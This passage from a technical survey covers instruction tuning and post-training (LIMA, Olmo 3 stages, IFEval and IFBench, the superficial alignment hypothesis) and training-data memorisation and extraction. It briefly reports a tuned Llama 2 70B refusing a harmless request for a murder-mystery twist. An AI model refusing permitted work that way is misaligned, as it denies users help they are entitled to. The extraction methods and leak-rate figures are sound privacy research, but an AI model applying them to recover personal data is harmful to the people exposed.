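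The researchers took this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model learns almost everything in pre-training and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use. LIMA's results are limited by their reliance on judges' preferences as the main measure, since the ChatGPT experiment showed how easily these reward style. The 43% against GPT-4 includes ties, so GPT-4 still won a majority of the comparisons. The researchers also acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial products and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could produce a weak answer. Selecting 1,000 excellent examples by hand also takes a lot of work.

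### Large open mixtures

Most open projects now use large data mixtures in which each part targets a particular skill. Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's 2024 post-training recipe, established this approach, and the institute adapted the recipe for OLMo 2. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the adapted mixture had 939,104 prompts. The developers selected good existing datasets and added synthetic ones. To vary the synthetic problems, they gave the model that wrote them descriptions of invented people.

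For Olmo 3 Instruct, the developers measured what each kind of training data contributed. They started with a mixture of 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 more examples of one kind, and fine-tuned OLMo 2 on the result. The table gives some of the scores. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, MATH contains mathematics problems, HumanEval contains coding problems, and AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge open-ended answers. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit requirements such as length limits.

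| Data added | BIG-Bench Hard | MATH | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 6.6 | 23.2 | 5.8 | 61.7 |
| FLAN | 35.0 | 6.6 | 21.3 | 5.8 | 60.3 |
| Explicit requirements | 24.7 | 7.9 | 14.6 | 5.5 | 74.1 |
| Mathematics | 23.9 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 54.0 |
| Code | 28.8 | 6.9 | 26.8 | 5.8 | 57.3 |
| WildChat | 30.7 | 6.9 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 59.7 |

Adding WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, more than tripled the AlpacaEval score, whereas adding FLAN did not raise that score but improved reasoning. This fits the criticism that rewritten language tasks do not resemble what users ask for. Nearly every addition also lowered at least one other score. Mathematics data, for example, doubled the MATH score but lowered the IFEval score by almost eight points. Each figure appears to come from a single model, so differences of a point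 or two may be noise.

The developers then removed incomplete and heavily repetitive responses, mentions of other companies' models, and material that did not suit a text model, such as requests for pictures. They also removed training examples that overlapped with the benchmarks. An example normally counted as overlapping if it contained at least half of a test item's eight-word sequences.

SmolLM3's instruction-tuning mixture has 22 datasets, with one billion tokens of ordinary responses and 0.8 billion tokens of responses with written-out reasoning. Hugging Face found few reasoning examples for everyday or multi-turn conversations, so it generated more with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. After post-training, the model was worse at handling very long texts. The developers traced the problem mainly to an earlier stage of reasoning training and fixed it by averaging the model's weights with those of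 an earlier version, in proportions of 0.9 to 0.1.

### The stages of Olmo 3 Instruct

The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Instruct makes a good worked case because the Allen Institute published its data, code and intermediate versions. Training after the base model had four stages:

| Stage | Number of examples | Contents of an example |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning | 2,268,468 | Prompt, worked reasoning and answer |
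| Supervised fine-tuning for chat | 2,152,112 | Prompt and direct answer |
| Direct preference optimisation | 259,922 | Prompt, preferred response and rejected response |
| Reinforcement learning | 171,950 | Prompt and a way to score responses |

Instruction tuning ends after the second stage. Up to that point, every example contains a response for the model to copy.

The Instruct model is trained on long reasoning first, even though it is supposed to answer directly. The developers compared training with and without this first stage and found that it raised the average score from 44.5 to 47.8. After the second stage, the model no longer wrote out its reasoning, and its answers remained short. *WildTrace* fine-tuned the base model directly on the chat data, so it reproduced the settings of the second stage but skipped the first.

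The chat data include 302,406 prompts from WildChat, along with about 329,000 prompts on coding, 270,000 on mathematics, 228,000 on tool use and 110,000 on safety. They also include 136,833 prompts with explicit requirements, and larger sets of logic puzzles and other checkable reasoning problems. Many of the older prompts came with responses from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which the developers replaced with responses from GPT-4.1.

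For preference training, the developers needed pairs of responses that clearly differed in quality. For many pairs, they used Qwen3 32B's response as the preferred one and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B's as the rejected one. For others, GPT-4.1 judged responses from several models. An early version of this second method did not improve on the older OLMo 2 data, probably because all the models were good and the paired responses differed too little. Adding weaker models and always rejecting the worst response fixed this.

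An experiment on the reasoning version shows why the developers did not just continue with supervised fine-tuning. They took a fine-tuned model that averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks and trained it further on responses from Qwen3 32B. The average fell to 64.5, although Qwen3 32B itself scored 83.2. When they used the same responses as the preferred ones in preference pairs, with responses from Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected ones, the average rose to 72.9. The developers suspect that the model had already trained on better examples, so copying Qwen3 32B's responses made it worse, while the contrast with much weaker responses was still useful.

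The preference stage made one pass with a learning rate of 0.000001, 80 times lower than in supervised fine-tuning. The loss was a version of the DPO loss that divides each response's term by the response's length. Stronger models tend to write longer answers, which can teach a model to be wordy. To limit this in ordinary conversation, the developers dropped chat pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens.

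In the last stage, the model wrote eight responses to each prompt. Mathematics answers were compared with a known solution, code had to pass tests, and a language model judged open-ended chat. For 38,000 prompts with explicit requirements, a program awarded 1 if the response met them all and 0 otherwise. The training method, a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the average score of the eight responses from each score. If two responses score 1 and six score 0, the average is 0.25, so the successes get 0.75 and the failures −0.25. Training then makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely. Groups in which all eight responses score the same provide no training signal and are discarded. Unlike InstructGPT's training, this stage had no KL penalty.

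The benchmark scores show where the improvements came from:

| Benchmark | After chat fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |

By the end of instruction tuning, the model already met explicit requirements fairly well. Preference training roughly doubled the AlpacaEval score, and much of the improvement in mathematics also came after instruction tuning. Reinforcement learning lowered factual recall below its starting point. A good part of what made the finished model useful therefore came from later training, which the common label "instruction-tuned" leaves out.

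Not every recipe goes on to reinforcement learning. SmolLM3's stopped after a preference stage that used a variant of DPO.

### Scoring instruction following

Human preferences are expensive to collect and, as the imitation results showed, easily swayed by style. IFEval, a benchmark that Google researchers introduced in 2023, avoids both problems by testing only what a short program can check. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) reports that it has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, such as meeting a word count or including a keyword. A prompt might ask for a product description in fewer than 100 words that mentions "waterproof" twice. The program would check the length and the keyword, but not the quality of the description.

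Researchers report IFEval accuracy by requirement or by prompt, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) includes both. Suppose one prompt has three requirements and the model meets two, while another has one requirement and the model meets it. Accuracy is 75% by requirement, since the model met three of four, but 50% by prompt, since a prompt counts only if the response meets all its requirements. Each measure also has a strict and a loose version. The loose version checks the response again after removing the first or last line and some formatting, so that an opening such as "Sure, here it is" does not make a good response fail. A published IFEval score is hard to interpret without knowing which version it uses.

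Pyatkin and colleagues report that some models with only 2 billion weights score above 80% on IFEval. They suspected that developers had trained specifically for IFEval's 25 types of requirement, and built IFBench to find out. Its 300 test prompts combine 58 new types of requirement with real user prompts that had not been released. One requirement is to include two statements for every question in the response. Others involve counting, copying parts of the prompt, or controlling individual words and characters. In mid-2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

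The following results from *Olmo 3* date from late 2025, when its developers tested all of these models with the same software:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.4 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 86.5 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3 VL 32B, with reasoning | 85.5 | 55.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 88.8 | 39.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 93.8 | 68.1 |

The first three models score within about a point of each other on IFEval but are 24 points apart on IFBench. IFEval no longer separates good models well. Its scores also vary from run to run, with a typical standard deviation of nearly 0.9 points in the Olmo 3 developers' tests, so the difference between 81.7 and 82.0 after preference training is too small to be meaningful.

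The new types are harder partly because they are intrinsically difficult, so the gap between the two benchmarks is not a clean measure of overfitting. Pyatkin and colleagues got more direct evidence by training the 8-billion-weight Tülu 3 with reinforcement learning after its DPO stage, using the IFEval types of requirement and 29 others that appear in neither benchmark. IFEval accuracy rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and IFBench accuracy from 25.5 to 44.6. Training therefore carried over to new types to some extent, but the model was still much better at the types it was trained on. Changing only the numbers in a requirement also mattered. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on limits of 1 to 20.

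Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also used requirement types from IFEval, so its IFEval score partly reflects practice on them. Its IFBench score is more informative because the developers kept IFBench's requirement types out of training, though the same institute built both the benchmark and the model. Extending the reinforcement learning of the 32-billion-weight reasoning model from 750 to 2,300 steps raised its IFBench score from 47.6 to 68.1, while its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

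Pyatkin and colleagues found a larger trade-off of the same kind. Their training lowered Tülu 3's AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 21.3. If asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, a model trained this way tends to follow the rule but write a worse recipe. The researchers suggest adding a reward for general quality. The Olmo 3 developers found that mixing in chat prompts, with a language model judging the responses, kept AlpacaEval scores high without lowering IFEval scores.

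A simple program cannot check whether a response follows many ordinary instructions, such as a request to explain a contract to a worried tenant, which involves tone, accuracy and judgement. InFoBench handles such cases by splitting 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. The requirements in IFBench apply to the whole response, so *LIFT* (2026) adds some that apply to only part of it, as well as requirements about content. A benchmark that uses a language model as judge can cover more of what people want, but it brings back the risk that a confident style will raise scores.

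## What instruction tuning changes and what it leaves in place

LIMA achieved good results with 1,000 training examples. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns little more than a format from so little data, because almost all its knowledge and abilities come from pre-training. In terms of the earlier sum over document types, tuning would make the model more likely to treat a prompt as part of a document where answers follow requests, but would do little to change the answers it gives in such a document. If so, tuning also leaves unwanted material mostly in place.

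### Evidence that tuning selects a format

LIMA needed little data and LoRA trains few weights, and both facts are arguments for the hypothesis. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing tuned and base models token by token. A tuned model answered 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same request and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice.

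The base model Llama 2 7B ranked the token its chat version chose first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Results were similar for two other pairs of models, whose tuned versions had no preference training. The tokens that the base model ranked low were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or the beginnings of refusals. In one response about a dog breed, the base model ranked the answer, "Chihuahua", first, along with most of the details about the dog's size. The base and chat models differed most at the start of a response.

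This comparison probably makes the base model look better than it is, because it was always continuing the tuned model's text. After "Thank you for asking! The", an answer is the obvious continuation, but the base model might never have written those words. High agreement can also hide important differences. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, point out that a strong chess program might agree with a weak one on 95% of moves, yet it could still be hard to work out which of the other 5% to change.

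Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour from a fixed prompt, which they call URIAL. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and contains three example conversations and general instructions for an assistant. The example answers copy the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a detailed list and a short summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The table gives the average scores.

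| Model | Base, request only | Base with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The prompt closed most of the gap for the weakest base model and more than closed it for the other two. However, the researchers had chosen a style that people tend to like, and, as with the imitation models described earlier, style can easily raise a judge's scores. Lin and colleagues say tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and models that act as agents.

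### Learning to follow instructions from responses alone

If pre-training already teaches a model how responses relate to instructions, tuning should work even when the training data contain no instructions. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested this with a method they call response tuning. They deleted the instructions from ordinary instruction data and trained the model on the responses alone, each preceded by the marker that opens the assistant's turn. At test time, they put an instruction before the marker as usual.

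The researchers applied response tuning, which trains a model on responses without the instructions, to four base models with 2 to 9 billion weights. The responses came from Alpaca, LIMA and Dolly, a set of 15,000 human-written examples. Human evaluators judged 90% of the responses from the tuned Gemma 2 9B acceptable, averaged over the three datasets. GPT-4 preferred the response-tuned version in 40% of direct comparisons with a version trained on the same data with instructions. The untuned models rarely produced a valid response. When the researchers added refusals that explained a safety policy to the training data, the models learned to refuse unsafe requests, although they had seen none in training.

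Including the instructions in training helped the model follow the details of a prompt. On InFoBench, Llama 3.1 8B met 77% of the separate requirements after instruction tuning and 69% after response tuning. In one case, both versions wrote exam questions about thermodynamics, but only the instruction-tuned one put the keywords where the prompt asked.

Hewitt and colleagues found much the same with Llama 2 7B and a 7-billion-weight OLMo model. Response-tuned models won more than 40% of comparisons with instruction-tuned ones, while base models won less than 10%. The researchers also found that a base model given an instruction already assigns a higher probability to a good response to that instruction than to a good response to a randomly chosen instruction. But it assigns a higher probability to other text, such as further questions, than to either response.

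Hewitt and colleagues then fine-tuned models to do one narrow task each: writing short Python programs, solving school mathematics problems, or writing poems, recipes or records of chess games. All but the chess models became much better than the base model at following general instructions. A model trained only on mathematics mostly gave a normal-looking recipe when asked for tiramisu. The researchers call this implicit instruction tuning because the model learns to follow instructions from data that do not teach it to. A company that fine-tunes a base model for one task may therefore end up with a general chatbot, and should test it as one.

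To see how simple the necessary change could be, the researchers wrote three rules by hand and combined them with a base model without training it. The rules give every token w a score, which softmax turns into a probability, and the combined model multiplies the two probabilities:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here x is the text so far, and Z rescales the results to sum to 1. Adding s to a token's score multiplies its odds against an unaffected token by eˢ. One rule raises the end marker's score steadily from 0 to 15 over 250 tokens, which multiplies its odds by about 20 at token 50 and by about 1,800 at token 125. Another lowers the scores of a few tokens, including the bracket used in the conversation markers. The third rule subtracts 1.5 from the score of any token already used in the response, which cuts its odds to less than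 a quarter of what they were.

With these rules, Llama 2 7B won about 24% of comparisons with a version fine-tuned on LIMA's data. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning teaches models these particular rules. Still, the experiment shows that a very small change can get a base model to stop repeating itself, finish its answer and follow instructions to some extent.

### Task complexity

These results all suggest that adapting a model takes few examples, weights or prompt tokens, but these quantities are hard to compare. The hypothesis also doesn't define "knowledge" or "format". Vergara-Browne and colleagues address both problems by measuring the length of the computer program needed to make a model do a task.

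They define a task T by its possible inputs, how likely each one is, and a rule for scoring outputs. In school mathematics, for instance, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at performance level δ is the length in bits of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \geq \delta\}$$

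A program that solved 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to understand written English. It could be much shorter if it had access to a language model's weights θ, which do not count towards its length. This gives the conditional complexity:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

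The first quantity minus the second is the amount of information the model contains about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many complex and useful tasks, a short program is enough to get high performance from a pre-trained model.

Nobody can compute these minimum lengths exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. The researchers built programs that contained a prompt, a small training set or a LoRA add-on, and calculated how far the model could compress the prompts and training text. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit and one with probability 0.01 takes about 6.6. This is the pre-training loss measured in bits. Text to which the model already assigns high probability therefore adds little to the program's length.

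The experiments used SmolLM3 and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, all taken from the end of the first pre-training stage. For Olmo 3, that was before midtraining added instruction data. The tasks were GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval.

Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the larger Olmo 3's score to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. In translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the smaller Olmo 3's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 22.63 to 34.43. The best IFEval scores required larger programs, of slightly over 1.25 megabytes. By comparison, the first stage of pre-training for the smaller Olmo 3 used about 23.7 terabytes of text. Prompts worked best for the shortest programs, small training sets for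 medium ones, and LoRA for the longest.

The researchers also compared versions of the smaller Olmo 3 from different points in training. With random weights, the best program they found solved 1.1% of the GSM8K problems. After pre-training, the best program solved 67.6%, but it was about 5 million bits long, and the best IFEval score required about 25 million bits. After post-training, making programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training therefore cut the program length needed for strong performance by a factor of hundreds on GSM8K and thousands on IFEval.

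Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Making existing abilities easier to reach may not explain all of these gains, and the post-training data for both models included examples related to the two benchmarks. The post-trained models had also gone through preference training, so the results do not isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

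The new definition makes the hypothesis measurable but harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for the adaptation to count as superficial. Their upper limits on program length can show that a short program is enough for a task, but not that a long one is necessary.

### What more training adds

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that the hypothesis is an oversimplification. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that take several steps to answer. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

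$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If b were 5, ten times as much data would multiply the score by about 1.6. The rise has to level off eventually, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but it continued well past the point where LIMA's responses had stopped improving.

The researchers also compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained on 1,000 examples. One used LIMA's data and solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems. The other used GSM8K's own training problems and solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the other version 0.24% of the time. Most of the evidence for the hypothesis depends on this kind of comparison, which here failed to identify the more accurate model.

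They then had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, as the hypothesis would suggest, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say Lambert raises a similar objection. They reply that both critics take the hypothesis to mean that performance should reach its limit after very little training. Under the new definition, a task can be easy to do fairly well but hard to do very well. Their own results fit this, since programs much larger than 151 kilobytes barely improved Olmo 3's 78.4% on GSM8K. They suggest that scoring much higher may take considerably more information.

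This reply deals with the mathematics results fairly well, but facts the model has never seen are a harder case. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's pre-training and wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each. A two-step question might ask for the father of the year's most-streamed artist. Fine-tuning the base model on the events raised its accuracy from 8% to 65% on direct questions and from 12% to 37% on two-step questions. A model they had first trained in multi-step reasoning reached 81% and 55%. The fine-tuning data used the direct questions themselves, so the direct-question scores partly reflect memorisation. But the two-step results show that fine-tuning can add knowledge the model can use, which rules out the strictest version of the hypothesis.

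### Where in the network tuning acts

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and tuning changes some more than others. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared base and supervised fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and four sizes of OLMo 2. They measured how similar the two versions' internal activations were at each layer, with 1 meaning that the activations had the same structure. In the largest model, with 32 billion weights, similarity stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. When they fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight model themselves, the last layer's weights changed about twice as much as those of the early layers.

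These results suggest that tuning mainly affects the last steps before the model chooses a token, which would fit a change of style. However, the layers that change most are not necessarily the best to train. Zhao and colleagues divided each model into five blocks of layers and added LoRA only to some of them. With OLMo 2 7B, training one middle block gave 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% for training every layer. The advantage was only about three points in the 13B and 32B models. In the smallest model, training only the last block gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. Improving at mathematics evidently requires changing earlier processing as well as the final choice of words.

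Xu's study of analogies found that, even before instruction tuning, every base model had different activations for requests for analogies and requests for literal explanations. In the Qwen2.5 models, this difference pointed in almost the same direction before and after tuning, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. In Gemma 2, the similarity was only 0.37 to 0.66, so tuning apparently reorganised the model's internal processing considerably.

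### Side effects

Tuning on new facts can make a model hallucinate, or state false information as though it were true. Raghavendra and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and others as evidence, and their own news experiment also supports this. After training on the 100 events, the base model still got 63% of the two-step questions wrong, often making up details of the event. Training in multi-step reasoning beforehand reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. Putting the event in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning, and the reasoning-trained model then got 71% of the two-step questions right.

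Tuning can also lower scores on tests that the base model did well on. An and colleagues measured this after instruction tuning on a version of Alpaca's data with responses from GPT-4:

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | Gemma 2 9B, base | Gemma 2 9B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 63.4 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 65.2 |
| ARC (reasoning) | 66.3 | 58.5 | 74.4 | 61.3 |
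| GSM8K (mathematics) | 55.7 | 51.0 | 69.9 | 67.8 |
| OpenbookQA (knowledge) | 33.6 | 37.4 | 33.8 | 39.0 |
| Average of six tests | 59.9 | 56.2 | 64.9 | 60.5 |

Poorly matched data can do much more damage. Lin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wang and others in which training a 13-billion-weight LLaMA on *Self-Instruct* data lowered its MMLU score from 42.5 to 30.3. Training it on *Super-NaturalInstructions* lowered its score on BIG-Bench Hard's reasoning tasks from 36.9 to 2.8. A benchmark score can fall because a model has lost an ability or because it no longer uses it, and it seems unlikely that this model had lost nearly all its ability to reason. Most answers in *Super-NaturalInstructions* are short, so the model may have learned to answer without working through the problem.

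Lin and colleagues asked two versions of Mistral 7B whether Facebook had changed its name. The base model, given the URIAL prompt, correctly answered that the company was now called Meta, while the tuned version said the name had not changed. The researchers took this as a sign of forgetting, but a single question cannot show whether the tuned model had lost the fact. They also found that the chat version of Llama 2 70B refused a harmless request for a twist in a murder mystery.

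Tuned models also tend to produce less varied output. One way to measure variety is to take the exponential of the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which gives the effective number of choices. If a base model gives four possible opening tokens a probability of 0.25 each, it has four effective choices. If tuning raises one of them to 0.97 and lowers the others to 0.01 each, the number falls to about 1.2. Later choices narrow too, because each one depends on the text so far.

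*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested whether a few stylistic words are enough to cause this narrowing. A base model, Llama 3 70B, wrote most of each response, but whenever its most likely next word had a low probability, the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied one word. A few of these words made the base model's output probabilities as concentrated as a tuned model's. This suggests that the base model could already produce such uniform text and that the added words led it to do so.

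### Earlier behaviour can return

If tuning mostly selects among behaviours that the model already has, further training should be able to select different ones. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how this happens. Suppose a model has learned to begin nearly every refusal in the same way. If later training data contain different openings, the usual opening's score falls the most, because each gradient step lowers the competing tokens' scores in proportion to their probabilities. The account therefore predicts that tuning on less varied data is easier to reverse, and the paper's experiments with safety training were consistent with this.

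They also found that after later training had weakened a behaviour from the first round of tuning, the model relearned it faster than it had learned it the first time. This happened with safety training and with training on the sentiment of a text. A model can therefore retain something of what it has learned even when its ordinary output no longer shows it.

There is little reason to expect instruction tuning to erase text that a model stored during pre-training. The instruction-tuning loss covers only the responses in the training set. It does not penalise a model for being able to recite a novel or a phone number from its pre-training data, so any forgetting of that text would be a side effect. Tuned models can still reproduce long passages from books. This does not prove that a particular passage survives, and neither do the short programs of Vergara-Browne and colleagues. Those programs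 show that a model may need to gain very little, but they do not limit how much it might lose, since a few lines of code could set every weight to zero.

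## How models come to store and repeat their training text

Instruction tuning leaves most of what a base model has learned in place, including any training text it can reproduce word for word. The model stores this text as an unintended by-product of next-token prediction, because it can predict some tokens well only by memorizing them.

### Why prediction leads to memorisation

A model can predict many tokens from general patterns. In a phone number, it can use these patterns to predict that a digit comes next, but not which one. Suppose each digit is one token. A model that hasn't memorised the number can do no better than give every possible digit a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.30 per digit and 23.0 for a ten-digit number. A model that has stored the number can bring this loss close to zero, so training to reduce the pre-training loss favours storing it.

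Training on other text can weaken this memorisation. The network has a limited number of weights, and each gradient step for one passage also changes weights that other passages depend on. Later steps may undo the small change from a number that appears once, but training on a number that appears on a thousand pages pushes the weights in the same direction a thousand times. Even so, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers do not fully understand why models memorise some passages and not others.

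The classic study, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022), gave models the beginning of a training passage and checked whether the continuation matched the original. Models reproduced more passages when the model was larger, when the training data contained more copies of the passage, and when the prompt was longer. All three relationships were roughly log-linear, so going from 10 copies to 100 raised the share of reproduced passages by about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

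Repeated passages get more gradient steps, which makes the model more likely to memorize them. This is one reason developers remove duplicates before training. A larger model also has more weights available for details that help with only one passage. A longer prompt can narrow down which text comes next, without changing what the model has stored. The words "Call me on" come before many phone numbers, while a whole paragraph from someone's web page may come before only one. A model can therefore have a passage in its weights even if it fails to produce it from a short prompt.

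### Verbatim text, personal facts and general knowledge

Verbatim text is a particular string of words, such as a page of a novel, and a program can detect it by comparing the model's output with the original.

Leaks of personal facts are harder to test for than copied text. A model might state that a named woman has diabetes in words that don't appear on any web page. The leak could harm her as much as a copied medical record would, but a test for matching text would miss it. A correct statement is also not always a leak. A model may state that Giulia Rossi speaks Italian based only on her name, with nothing about her in its training text.

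Models learn general knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France, from so many documents that removing any one of them would make almost no difference.

In an experiment reported in *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 continued the opening of *A Game of Thrones* with a scene that had the same characters and much the same events as the book. The model had evidently learned a good deal about the book, but its score was exactly 0% because the researchers' program found no matching passage long enough to count. Most research measures verbatim text because it is the easiest to verify, so little can be inferred from a low score about what else a model has learned.

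### The probability of repeating a passage

The standard test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether its most probable continuation matches the other 50 exactly. This gives a yes-or-no result, but chat services usually draw tokens at random, so the same prompt may sometimes produce the passage and sometimes not.

Probabilistic extraction measures how often this would happen. For a passage z with 100 tokens, it multiplies the probabilities of the last 50, each given all the tokens before it:

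$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} P(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

Researchers do not need to generate anything to calculate this. They run the passage through the model once and read off the probabilities. If the result is p, the number of attempts n needed for an even chance of seeing the passage at least once is the smallest whole number that satisfies:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

Small differences in the probability of each token have a large effect over 50 tokens:

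| Probability of each token | Probability of the whole passage | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 36% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 9 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 135 |
| 0.80 | 0.0014% | about 48,600 |

In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of generating it, which corresponds to an average probability of about 0.87 per token.

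Requiring an exact match misses many near-copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model, reproduced one passage exactly with a probability of 14.3%. Its most probable continuation had slightly different wording, so the standard test would have missed the passage. Also counting two near-identical versions raised the total probability to 35.8%. For the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2, allowing small differences raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%.

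Rare leaks matter when many people use a model. Suppose an assistant repeats someone's private details in one answer per million. A tester who read 10,000 answers would have a 99% chance of seeing no leak, but at a billion answers a day, the assistant would leak a thousand times a day. The percentages in the table cannot be used as this kind of leak rate, because they apply to a prompt that already contains the 50 tokens before the passage, which few users happen to type.

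For this reason, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) treats the results of tests that prompt the model with the true beginning of a passage as a loose upper bound on what an attacker could recover, and the results of actual attacks as a loose lower bound. The *Gatsby* example shows that even the upper bound can be too low if the test accepts only one exact continuation.

### When a match is evidence of memorisation

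A model can also produce a training passage without having memorised it, if the passage is easy to predict or the prompt reveals it. A chatbot asked to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, found the same problem in a published method that searches for a prompt shorter than the text it produces. The method had seemed to show that models memorise a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It worked for that line on Llama 2 13B, but it worked just as well for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The method's success therefore does not show that Llama 2 memorised Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

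Their solution is to run the same test on similar text that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training data ended. Suppose there are N of these control passages. To test a candidate passage s, the researchers count how many controls the model finds at least as easy to generate:

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as } s}{N + 1}$$

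With 999 controls, for example, a passage that scores higher than all of them gets 1/1,000, or 0.001. If 20 controls score at least as high, it gets 0.021. A researcher who chooses a limit of 0.01 in advance would claim memorisation only in the first case. If the controls are comparable, this procedure wrongly flags at most 1% of unseen passages.

The researchers applied the standard test to 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, but had the model complete only 10 tokens of each. The model completed 7.54% of them correctly, compared with about 1.84% of passages that were not in its training data. Predictability alone would therefore account for roughly 24% of the apparent cases of memorisation.

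A model may still store a passage that fails the test, because it might produce the passage under a different prompt. The method limits false alarms but does not measure how much stored text it misses. It also needs suitable controls, which are harder to find for commercial models whose developers do not publish their training data.

### Personal data

Evidence that language models leak personal data predates ChatGPT. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and selected 1,800 outputs that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 were training text. Of these, 32 contained contact details, half of which belonged to private individuals. Some of the memorised text appeared in only one training document, so information published on a single page can still leak.

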